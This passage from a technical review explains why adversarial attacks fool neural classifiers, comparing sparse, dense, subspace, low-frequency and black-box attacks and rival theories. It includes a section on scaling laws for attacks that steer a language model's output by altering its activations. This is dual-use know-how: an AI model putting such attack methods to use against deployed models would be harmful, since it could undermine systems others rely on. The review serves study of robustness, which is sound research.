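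The number of dimensions also matters much more to the dense attacker. Suppose the picture had twice as many values, all with weights of 0.01, and the gap were still 1. The dense attacker would need to change each value by only 0.016, half as much as before, but the sparse attacker would still have to change 100 values. Extra values help a sparse attacker only if some of them have larger weights than the existing ones.

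### Even and uneven weights

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over d features:

$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

E is 1 when all the weights have the same size, and 1/d when only one weight is nonzero. For the first two classifiers in the table, it is 1 and 0.013. E also links the two kinds of attack, because by the dual-norm formula the ℓ1 distance to the boundary is dE times the ℓ∞ distance. This factor is 3,072 for the even classifier and 41 for the uneven one.

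The same duality shows how to train a linear classifier against each attack. Demontis and colleagues build on a proof that, for a support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier), training against the worst changes within a budget is equivalent to adding a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Against ℓ1 changes, the penalty falls on the largest weight, which makes the weights more even. Against ℓ∞ changes, it falls on the sum of the weights, which tends to drive many of them to zero and leaves the rest to do the work. The best protection against one attack therefore shapes the weights in nearly the opposite way to the best protection against the other, even though both attacks work through the same sum. (A formal trade-off theorem comes up later, with the view that the attacks exploit different features.)

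Demontis and colleagues tested the part of this about sparse attacks on two security tasks, a spam filter that checked for 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files that counted 114 keywords. As the attacker changed more features, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly. The evenness measure, E, was a less reliable guide. On the PDF files, one classifier had less even weights than a standard support vector machine but still resisted the attack better. They explain that their attacker could only add keywords, while E is based on the assumption that features can move in both directions.

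*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports experiments on dense attacks. The experimenters repeatedly set weights of linear classifiers to zero and attacked the results. The pruned classifiers tended to resist ℓ∞ attacks better, but the ℓ2 change needed to fool them stayed about the same or shrank slightly, until so few weights were left that accuracy on ordinary pictures suffered. The last column of the table has the same pattern. After the 3,062 small weights are removed, the dense attack has to be four times as large, but the ℓ2 distance hardly changes, because small weights add far more to a sum than to a sum of squares. The sparse attack still needs to change only one value.

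### How nearly linear real networks are

The formulas are exact for a weighted sum, but a deep network is not a weighted sum. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that designers make deep networks behave much like one. Rectified linear units, a standard building block, pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones, which makes networks easy to train. Developers tune even networks with curved response functions to operate mostly where the curve is nearly straight.

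"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first cites the success of attacks that take a single step along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, with a large budget of 0.25, this attack raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. It also fooled a deep "maxout" network, built from piecewise-linear units, on 89.4% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The paper also plots the deep network's ten class scores as one MNIST picture moves steadily along the attack direction. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range instead of appearing in isolated pockets.

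A radial basis function (RBF) network is less linear and gives a confident answer only near patterns it has stored. The attack still made the network misclassify 55.4% of pictures, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. The comparison is imperfect, because RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted attack ended with high error on the training data.

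Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether deep networks make the same mistakes as linear ones. They attacked a maxout network and gave the resulting images to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that linearity doesn't explain all of the maxout network's errors.

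All of this evidence comes from dense attacks. It supports the claim that a network is close to linear along the direction that changes every value a little, but it doesn't show whether the weights are uneven enough for one pixel to matter.

### Attacks on randomly chosen values

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, by Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, tests the linear view on attackers who control only part of the input. For each picture, the experimenters picked a random set of its values and ran PGD for 16 steps, changing only those values. They did this for a small network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, under many combinations of budget and set size. For MNIST with an ℓ2 budget, they also tried random directions that could involve every pixel, and found similar results.

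In their notation, dim V is the number of values or directions the attacker controls and dim X the number of values in the picture. For a given network and a budget with p > 1, success turned out to depend on a single quantity:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}$$

When the experimenters plotted success against this quantity, the curves for different set sizes nearly coincided. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the values needs ten times the ℓ∞ budget, or about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget, to succeed as often as one who controls the whole picture. For a random hundredth, the factors are 100 and 10.

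The law follows from the dual-norm formula. An attacker who controls d of the n values can use only their weights, so the distance to the boundary is the score gap divided by the q-norm of those d weights. In a random selection, the average of |wᵢ|^q is on average the same as in the whole picture. The sum of these terms therefore shrinks by d/n, and taking the q-th root gives the factor in the law. (The step from the average to its root is exact for ℓ∞ budgets and approximate for the others.)

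Success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. According to the law, a larger budget makes up for controlling fewer dimensions, so it would lower this threshold. But the valid range of pixel values imposes a hard limit. If a dense attack needs to change every value in the picture by 8/255, an attacker who controls fewer than about 3% of the values, chosen at random, would have to change each of them by more than the full range.

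The law was derived from a weighted sum, so its close fit to three deep networks is good evidence for the linear view. But the fit breaks down at p = 1, and ℓ1 is the budget in this experiment that comes closest to describing a sparse attack. With p = 1, q is infinite and the exponent 1/q is zero, so the law predicts that the size of the set makes no difference. This would be true if every random set contained a weight about as large as the largest in the whole picture, as is the case for the even classifier in the table. But for the classifier with ten heavy weights, a random tenth of the values misses all ten about 35% of the time, and the attacker then needs an ℓ1 budget of 100 instead of 1.

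Godfrey and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming the weights follow a bell curve. The correction compares the largest weight expected in the random set with the largest expected in the whole picture. For a tenth of the 784 values in an MNIST picture, the ratio is about 0.77, so the attacker should need only 1.3 times the budget. On MNIST, the correction worked reasonably well for the smallest sets but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones.

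The ℓ1 attacks may have been weak. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which cannot happen with a perfect attack because a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does. Godfrey and colleagues also tried changing only the value with the largest gradient at each step, the theoretically correct choice for ℓ1. This failed on ImageNet, and they suspect that was because a 16-step attack could change at most 16 values.

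### Chosen values and uneven gradients

Random selection also tends to miss the weights that a sparse attacker looks for. In the classifier with ten heavy weights, a random 1% of the values includes none of the heavily weighted ones about 90% of the time, and the attack then works exactly as it would against the even classifier. The scaling law can therefore hold for nearly all small random sets even when changing one well-chosen value would change the label. Godfrey and colleagues point out that specific subspaces probably allow higher success rates than random ones, and the next section gives bounds for subspaces that an attacker chooses.

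In real networks, the gap between random and chosen values is large, as Modas and colleagues found when they compared SparseFool with random changes. If the network is close to linear, its gradients must be uneven. How uneven follows from the two formulas. Suppose a dense attack needs a change of ε to each of n values, and a sparse attack succeeds with k values. Since no value can move by more than 1, the k weights must add up to at least the score gap, which equals εn times the average weight. Hence

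$$\frac{\text{average of the } k \text{ chosen weights}}{\text{average of all weights}} \ge \frac{\varepsilon n}{k}$$

The σ-zero attack changed a median of five of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture. If the smallest successful dense attack on such a picture changes each value by 1/255, those five values must have on average at least 118 times the influence of a typical value. If a dense change a tenth that size is enough, the ratio is about 12.

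Non-linearity could also explain part of the gap. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a colour picture receives 27 values. A dense attack changes each of them by about 0.03, while turning one pixel from black to white changes three of them by 1. The one-pixel change is much more likely to switch units in the network on or off, and the gradient at the original picture doesn't account for that. So a pixel could have a large effect when it changes completely, even if its gradient is ordinary.

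The success of gradient-guided sparse attacks, such as Croce and Hein's version of PGD, suggests that uneven gradients are at least a large part of the reason sparse attacks work. But that attack recalculates the gradient after every step, so its success shows that gradients help locate vulnerable pixels along the way. It is weaker evidence that one fixed set of weights describes the whole attack. The linear view also predicts that, among pictures that need dense changes of the same size, those with the most uneven gradients should need the fewest changed pixels. Researchers could check this picture by picture.

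### The rival explanation from concentration of measure

Another explanation covers both attacks and requires no assumptions about how the network computes its score. It is based on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any region that contains at least half of them.

If each of a picture's n values is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the picture's typical distance from any flat boundary through the centre of the space of possible pictures is about 0.29, however large n is. The longest distance across the space grows as √n and is about 55 for CIFAR-10 pictures. Nearly every random picture is therefore very close to the boundary compared with the size of the space.

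Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved bounds of this kind for every classifier, however curved its boundaries. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. Let U be the highest density of the pictures in that class, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole space. Then, with probability at least

$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/n}$$

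a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or can be misclassified after a change to at most k values. They have a similar theorem for ℓ2 changes. If the pictures are spread evenly, it guarantees that an ℓ2 change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of them.

The sparse theorem's guarantee requires changing many more values than successful attacks change in practice. For CIFAR-10 pictures with U = 1, the guarantee is empty until the attacker changes 47 values, so it doesn't apply to one-pixel attacks. It covers half the pictures at 66 values. For ImageNet, covering half the pictures takes 457 values, whereas σ-zero needed a median of five. Concentration might explain why some sparse attack always exists, but even under favourable assumptions it doesn't explain why so few changes are enough.

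The theory also does not explain the most common dense attacks well. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the theorem gives the same guarantee as under an ℓ2 budget of the same size, and at 8/255 it guarantees nothing, even for evenly spread images. Shafahi and colleagues show that the weakness is not only in the proof, because some regions of the cube nearly match the bound.

Godfrey and colleagues also compared their measurements with this theory. From the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues, they derived the prediction that an attack's success under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets doesn't depend on the number of dimensions the attacker controls. They call this prediction "not obviously consistent" with their results. They don't call it inconsistent, because the theory is a chain of inequalities and slightly different approximations might change the prediction.

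### Whether real pictures meet the assumptions

These bounds depend on U. If the pictures of a class occupy a tiny part of the space, U is so large that the bounds guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues concluded from this that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical copies, doesn't reduce the best achievable robustness. The ℓ2 change needed to fool a classifier grows in proportion to the width of the picture.

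Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training, but networks with adversarial training behaved as the theorem predicted. CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 values, were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136. Shafahi and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10 pictures are more varied and spread over more of the space.

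Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, noted that it was unclear whether the theorems apply to real images, and developed a method to estimate concentration from a dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examined how image resolution affects concentration. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, and fitted a box around the images in each class. They expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more tightly confined class.

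For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At these values, the ℓ2 theorem gives no guarantee for changes of the size that succeeds in practice. At λ = 0.80, the sparse theorem gives a guarantee only if the attacker changes about 2,750 of the 3,072 values. Once λ exceeds 1, it gives none, however many values the attacker changes. The class averages exceeded 1 in all three datasets from 48 by 48 pixels upwards.

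The volume estimates are rough. To fill out the boxes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 pictures per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or more originals. The boxes may still miss much of the variety in a real class, which would make the class look more confined than it is.

If classes are this confined, robust classifiers might exist, in which case sparse attacks would be a failure of the networks people train rather than an unavoidable result of geometry. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) shows that this kind of confinement determines whether a classifier robust to ℓ0 changes can exist for a given distribution. The paper also presents a defence with guarantees, but its box-shaped decision regions are hard to train on anything more complicated than MNIST and a similar dataset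 of clothing pictures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks get easier as resolution rises, although their measurements undermine the theorems. They trained 192 networks of several designs, with and without defences, on the same pictures at four resolutions, and searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled each network. The table gives the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly, converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

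| Dataset | Typical change per value at 64 × 64, in steps of 1/255 | At 400 × 400 | Total ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | At 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The attacks became easier in that each value had to change less. The total length of the change grew, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that enlarging the pictures alone would give. This fits the linear view, in which small effects accumulate over more values and which needs no assumption about how the pictures are distributed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

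They did not test sparse attacks, for which the linear formula gives a different prediction. Suppose a developer doubles a picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four, and divides each weight by four to keep the score the same. A dense attack then needs the same change per value as before, but a sparse attack must change four times as many values. Higher resolution would make sparse attacks easier only if training concentrated more of the weight on a few pixels.

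## Attacks that change every pixel but have few degrees of freedom

Sparse and dense attacks differ in two ways. A dense attacker changes every value and has thousands of independent choices, while a sparse attacker changes few values and has few choices left after picking the pixels. If a network resists only one of these attacks, either difference could be the reason.

A subspace attack separates the number of pixels changed from the number of degrees of freedom, because the attacker can change every pixel but only by combining k fixed directions. A universal perturbation uses just one. Many attacks with few directions succeed without very large perturbations, so tailoring thousands of small changes to each picture can't be the only reason dense attacks work. Dohmatob and colleagues worked out conditions under which these low-dimensional attacks succeed.

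### How much of the gradient a subspace contains

Their theory covers classifiers with two classes and attacks with an ℓ2 budget. The fooling rate of a subspace V is the share of the pictures in one class that an ideal attacker can push across the boundary with a change inside V of length at most ε. It depends on the margins of the pictures and on the alignment of the subspace with the gradient:

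$$\alpha_V(x) = \frac{\|\Pi_V \nabla f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

Here Π_V keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in V. The alignment is 1 if V contains the gradient and 0 if V is perpendicular to it. When the score is a weighted sum, the distance to the boundary along directions in V is the margin divided by the alignment, so the attack succeeds on exactly the pictures with m(x) ≤ α_V(x)ε.

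The two-pixel classifier from the first section has a gradient of (3, 4) and a picture with a margin of 0.26. An attacker who must change both pixels equally has an alignment of 0.99 and needs a change of length 0.263, barely more than the minimum of 0.26. An attacker who must raise one pixel by as much as they lower the other has an alignment of only 0.14 and needs a change of length 1.84, which would take the pixels far outside their valid range. Both attackers change every pixel and have one degree of freedom, but the second needs a change seven times as long.

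In a deep network the gradient changes as the attacker moves, so the bound is looser. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, γ the share of pictures whose gradient is shorter than some length β, and δ the share whose alignment is below α. For budgets up to αβ/L, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the average fooling rate is at least

$$P\left(m(X) \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\right) - \delta - \gamma$$

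The theorem limits ε because a larger change could move the picture to a place where the gradient points in a different direction. If the gradient hardly changes within the attacker's reach, a tighter version of the theorem removes the factor of one half.

### Random directions

An attacker who knows nothing about the network can pick k directions at random. On average, they contain a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of input values, so the alignment is close to √(k/d). More precisely, it is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). The factor √(k/d) also appeared in the scaling law for randomly chosen values under an ℓ2 budget.

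Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate the bound with artificial pictures whose values all come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a flat boundary through the centre. The attacker gets k = √d random directions and a budget of ε = d^(1/4). The product of alignment and budget is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\;\varepsilon = d^{-1/4}\cdot d^{1/4} = 1$$

so the attack succeeds on every picture within a distance of 1 from the boundary. Distances from the boundary also follow a bell curve, and about 68% of the pictures in the class are that close.

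With 10,000 values per picture, this attacker has 100 directions and a budget of 10, while a typical picture has a length of 100. An attacker with all 10,000 directions would reach the same 68% with a budget of 1. Giving up 99% of the directions therefore makes the attack ten times as large, which is still only a tenth of the picture's length. In larger pictures the proportion is smaller, because it falls as d^(−1/4). (The 68% ignores the allowance t. With t = 0.03, the strict guarantee is that about 98% of random subspaces fool at least 52% of the pictures.)

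The same arithmetic helps explain why black-box attacks can succeed with few queries. Without access to gradients, the attacker must query the model to learn about each direction. SimBA, the attack from the first section, changed as few as 1,665 random values of an ImageNet picture. Restricted to a random set of that size, the gradient has about 10.5% of its full length, so the attacker needs about 9.5 times the ℓ2 budget of a full attack but has only a ninetieth as many values to explore.

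### Directions that many pictures share

An attacker can do much better than random if the gradients of different pictures point in similar directions. To measure this, Dohmatob and colleagues scale each gradient to length 1, call the result η(x), and study the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(X)\,\eta(X)^\top\right]$$

Its eigenvectors are orthogonal, and each eigenvalue is the average share of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to 1. If s_k is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors contains, on average, a share s_k of that squared length. No other k-dimensional subspace contains a larger average share.

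The theorem turns this average into a statement about individual pictures. For any α below √s_k, the share of pictures whose alignment is less than α is at most

$$\frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

The average squared alignment is s_k and no alignment can exceed 1, so only a limited share of the pictures can have a low alignment. If ten eigenvectors in a space of 3,072 dimensions account for half of the total, so that s₁₀ = 0.5, then at least a third of the pictures have an alignment of 0.5 or more. If the ten account for 90%, at least 87% of the pictures do. Ten random directions would have an alignment of about 0.057.

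(Dohmatob and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, which normally means subtracting the average gradient first. Their proof needs the version without the subtraction. In a linear classifier every picture has the same gradient, so subtracting the average would leave a matrix of zeros and hide the direction they all share.)

If the gradients of different pictures are unrelated and spread evenly over all directions, every eigenvalue is 1/d, and the best k directions are no better than random ones. A few very large eigenvalues mean that pictures have vulnerable directions in common. In this theory, these shared directions explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations, had already found successful ones in the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors, and Khrulkov and Oseledets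 built an attack on the top eigenvector in 2018. Universal perturbations tend to transfer between networks and datasets better than perturbations made for one picture.

The theorem covers slightly less than a universal perturbation requires, because it lets the attacker choose the sign of the change for each picture, while a universal perturbation has a fixed sign. When a classifier separates two classes using a weighted sum, a pattern that pushes pictures of one class towards the boundary pushes pictures of the other class away from it, so it can fool the classifier on only one class. A network with many classes doesn't have this restriction, since one pattern can push most pictures towards the same wrong class. Dohmatob and colleagues leave the theory for more than two classes to future work.

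Their proofs also don't cover fully trained networks. They apply to wide networks with random parameters in all but the last layer, and to two-layer networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values during training. Beyond these cases, the evidence is experimental. Dohmatob and colleagues trained LeNet to distinguish the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST, ran PGD inside random subspaces of different dimensions, and found fooling rates at or above the predicted minimum in every case.

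For the shared directions, they computed gradients for 1,000 pictures, took the top eigenvector and used it as a universal perturbation on separate test pictures. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with the allowed perturbation size. The predictions also held for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for an adversarially trained LeNet, where the fooling rate was only slightly lower.

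Dohmatob and colleagues calculated these predictions by treating the gradient as constant, which isn't true of a trained network. The agreement is therefore an empirical result, and it adds to the evidence that networks behave almost linearly over the distances that matter to an ℓ2 attacker.

### Low-frequency perturbations

An attacker can also choose directions without computing gradients, for example by using the discrete cosine transform. This transform expresses a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A perturbation made only of low frequencies is smooth and generally changes every pixel, but it has far fewer degrees of freedom than the picture has pixel values.

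By 2019, several attacks had improved when restricted to low frequencies, including a black-box attack that needed fewer queries. The improvement could have come from the smaller search space or from the low frequencies themselves. To test this, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and an iterative sign attack with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. The largest sets had 256 by 256 frequencies per colour channel, and the smallest had 32 by 32, about 1.1% of the total.

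Low frequencies always did better than other frequency sets of the same size, so a smaller search space alone did not explain the improvement. The table compares unrestricted attacks with attacks that kept the lowest 128 by 128 frequencies, about 18% of the total, under an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Network under attack | Steps | Success with all frequencies | Success with low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
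| Ordinary | 1 | 49% | 42% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 98% | 98% |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 11% | 43% |
| Adversarially trained | 10 | 96% | 94% |
| Adversarially trained, behind one of four filters | 10 | 33% to 46% | 75% to 94% |

The restriction to low frequencies could never help an ideal attacker with full knowledge of the network, because an unrestricted attacker can also use every low-frequency perturbation. The restriction helped when the search was too short, as in the single step against the adversarially trained network, or when the attacker prepared the perturbation on a different system from the one under attack. In the last row, for example, the attacker computed the perturbations without the filters that clean or distort each picture before the network classifies it. Effective low-frequency perturbations were evidently easier to find and more likely to still work on a different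 system.

The results for transfer between networks fit this interpretation. Perturbations computed on three adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary network on 19% of pictures without the restriction and 62% with it. The restriction did not help transfer between ordinary networks, where perturbations computed on three networks fooled a fourth on 70% of pictures without it and 65% with it.

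Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences had mostly removed weaknesses outside the low frequencies. They leave open whether low-frequency attacks are inherently hard to resist or whether adversarial training had included too few of them.

Restricting attacks to low frequencies gave no advantage on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Against an adversarially trained network that misclassified 12.9% of pictures without an attack, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 by 32 frequencies to 46.4% with the lowest 16 by 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of frequencies in such small pictures. Still, going from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16 frequencies removed three quarters of the attacker's degrees of freedom and lowered the success rate by only about eight percentage points.

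The comparison is also an imperfect test of small perturbations, because at 16/255 the low-frequency changes were visible when the attacker kept 128 by 128 frequencies or fewer, although a person would still recognize the same things in the picture. Smooth and noisy perturbations with the same ℓ∞ size can differ considerably in how noticeable they are.

### Learned directions for black-box attacks

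Good directions are most valuable to a black-box attacker, who cannot compute the target's gradients. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, learn such directions from a different network. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of a publicly available network on up to 9,000 pictures that need not resemble the target's training data.
2. Weight each gradient by a map of the regions that matter most to that network's decision.
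3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it, on the original and weighted gradients.
4. During the attack, draw random codes, convert them into full-size perturbations, and use the target's responses to estimate which way to move.

This improved existing attacks. One of them, HopSkipJump, uses only the label that the target returns. Against a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species, the median ℓ2 change it needed fell from 2.64 to 0.82. To reduce the network's accuracy to 66% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, the original attack used about 10,000 queries and the new version fewer than 1,000. The median fell less for some other networks, from 1.63 to 1.07 for an ImageNet network and from 2.94 to 2.51 for a classifier of car models. Liu and colleagues used 100 pictures each for the bird and car tests and 1,000 for the ImageNet test.

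The best evidence for shared directions comes from attacks using data largely unrelated to the target. Liu and colleagues trained a bird classifier from scratch and attacked it with an autoencoder trained on photographs of faces. The median change was about 0.76, compared with 1.81 for the original attack and about 0.6 for an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. A different network's gradients on pictures of faces were therefore useful for attacking the bird classifier.

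It is less clear what the autoencoder learned. The perturbations it produces form a curved surface rather than a linear subspace. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding a linear subspace, the attack did about as well as the original version. This is only weak evidence against a few shared linear directions, because they kept 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 pictures, so the linear method may have discarded very little. They also didn't compare the autoencoder with a simple restriction to low frequencies, so part of its gain could come from the smoothness of the perturbations.

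Liu and colleagues also argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently "low-rank", but their arguments concern single pictures. They point out that each gradient step combines at most one gradient per class, so for ImageNet's 1,000 classes the steps at a given point span at most 1,000 of about 150,000 dimensions. An ℓ∞ attack steps along the sign of the gradient, which can lie outside that space. The spanned directions can change from one step to the next, and two pictures may have none in common.

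They treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a grid of numbers and measured how well a few simple grids can approximate it. Keeping the strongest 20% of these grids raised the median ℓ2 size of one white-box attack only from 2.27 to 2.44. But a change to one pixel has rank 1, the lowest possible, so this measure can't distinguish a smooth dense perturbation from a sparse one. It also doesn't show whether different pictures share vulnerable directions.

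### Counting dimensions in language models

A more radical explanation is that only the number of dimensions matters. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested it on language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token by a long list of numbers, its activations. Fort's attacker changes the activations of a tokens directly and tries to dictate exactly which tokens the model produces next. The largest number the attacker could dictate followed the rule

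$$t_{\max} = \frac{\kappa f a}{n}$$

where f is the fraction of the activation values under the attacker's control, n is the number of different texts on which the same change must work, and κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Fort gives κ as about 119 in one place and 128 in another. Control over a single token's activations was therefore enough to dictate more than 100 tokens of output. If the same change has to work on ten texts, the attacker can dictate only a tenth as many tokens in each.

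Fort also expresses the relationship in bits. One token's activations in Pythia-1.4b are 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. A sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries roughly 2,000 bits, so the attacker uses about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. Across the models Fort tested, this ratio ranged from about 16 to 25. Attacks that replaced input tokens were much weaker, since each token offers far fewer choices, but their effect per bit was similar.

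Fort interprets this regularity as support for the idea that adversarial attacks result from a mismatch between large inputs and small outputs. However, the experiments limited the number of dimensions an attacker could change but not the size of the changes, which is closer to an ℓ0 budget. They show how much output an attacker can control with a given number of dimensions, but not why a small change is enough, which is what needs explaining in dense attacks.

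In images, the number of dimensions is not all that matters. Sharma and colleagues tested equally large sets of frequencies and got very different results, and SparseFool succeeded far more often than random changes to about as many values. A later version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), presents the results as upper bounds on how susceptible the models are. Fort writes that the work greatly extends the support for the dimensionality theory, but it comes from the same research programme and is not an independent test.

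### Shared directions and vulnerable pixels

Shared gradient directions are a good explanation for universal perturbations and other subspace attacks on images. They don't yet explain why changing a few pixels can make a network misclassify an image, because a network can be vulnerable to either kind of attack but not the other.

The previous section described two linear classifiers, one with 3,072 equal weights and one with ten heavy weights among thousands of light ones. Within each classifier, every picture has the same gradient, so a single direction aligns perfectly with all of them. Suppose a picture has an ℓ2 margin of 0.31 in both. A universal perturbation of that length then reaches the boundary in either classifier. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 1 needs to change 18 values in the even classifier and only one in the uneven classifier. The alignment and the margin,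 which determine the fooling rate of a subspace, are identical in both classifiers, so they can't be used to predict this difference.

Now suppose that each picture's label depends on a single value, whose position varies from picture to picture, with every position equally common. A sparse attacker who finds the right value can fool the classifier on every picture where changing it moves the score far enough. But the gradients have no direction in common. All the eigenvalues of Σ are 1/d, and no fixed set of k directions has a higher average squared alignment with the gradients than a random set.

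A subspace that works well for dense perturbations may contain very little of a sparse one. Averaged over all positions, a change to a single value has k/d of its squared length inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. The lowest 32 by 32 frequencies of Sharma and colleagues' pictures therefore contain, on average, about 1.1% of the squared length of a one-value change. Dense and sparse perturbations could still have related effects on the network, and the shared directions could have their largest entries at the pixels that sparse attackers choose. Establishing either would require comparing the two attacks on the same pictures.

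## The view that both exploit fragile features

The linear view explains how small effects add up to a wrong label, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns are real properties of the data that help predict the class but are easy for an attacker to reverse. A more recent account attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so disturbing one feature also disturbs others.

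Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks such as FGSM work because networks are nearly linear in the area around a picture. But they object that some adversarial examples violate this linearity, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. They also argue against the explanation from concentration of measure, pointing out that developers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

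### Useful features and robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct class, so a useful feature points the right way on average. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it continues to do so under attack:

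$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to picture x, and inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the class of unaltered pictures, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that correlates with the label, robust or not. Adversarial training removes the reward for non-robust features, because using them raises the error on attacked images.

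Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ. Suppose two classes of 32 by 32 colour pictures differ in three features. One pixel has a value of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The average over all 3,072 values is 0.51 in the first class and 0.49 in the second, and another pixel has the same two values. Each feature predicts the class perfectly. The table gives y · f(x) before and after the worst attack of each kind.

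| Feature | No attack | Every value moves by up to 8/255 | One pixel changes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel at 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | −1.25 |
| Average of the picture at 0.51 or 0.49 | 1 | −2.14 | at least 0.90 |
| Pixel at 0.51 or 0.49 | 1 | −2.14 | −50 |

If a network relied on features like the faint pixel in the last row, sparse and dense attacks would exploit the same features. If it relied on the strong pixel and the average, both attacks would exploit non-robust features but share none of them. So even if adversarial examples come from non-robust features, the two attacks may not share a cause. The next section develops the second case with a formal model.

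Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data. Vulnerability there arises from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, ℓ2, and the measure that suits the data. Suppose one input averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the best classifier gives the second ten times the weight, so an ℓ2 attacker concentrates on it. Adversarial training makes the classifier treat the second input as noisier than it is. A sparse attacker, who can change only one input but by any amount, could use either, so the mismatch also depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

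### Training on mislabelled pictures

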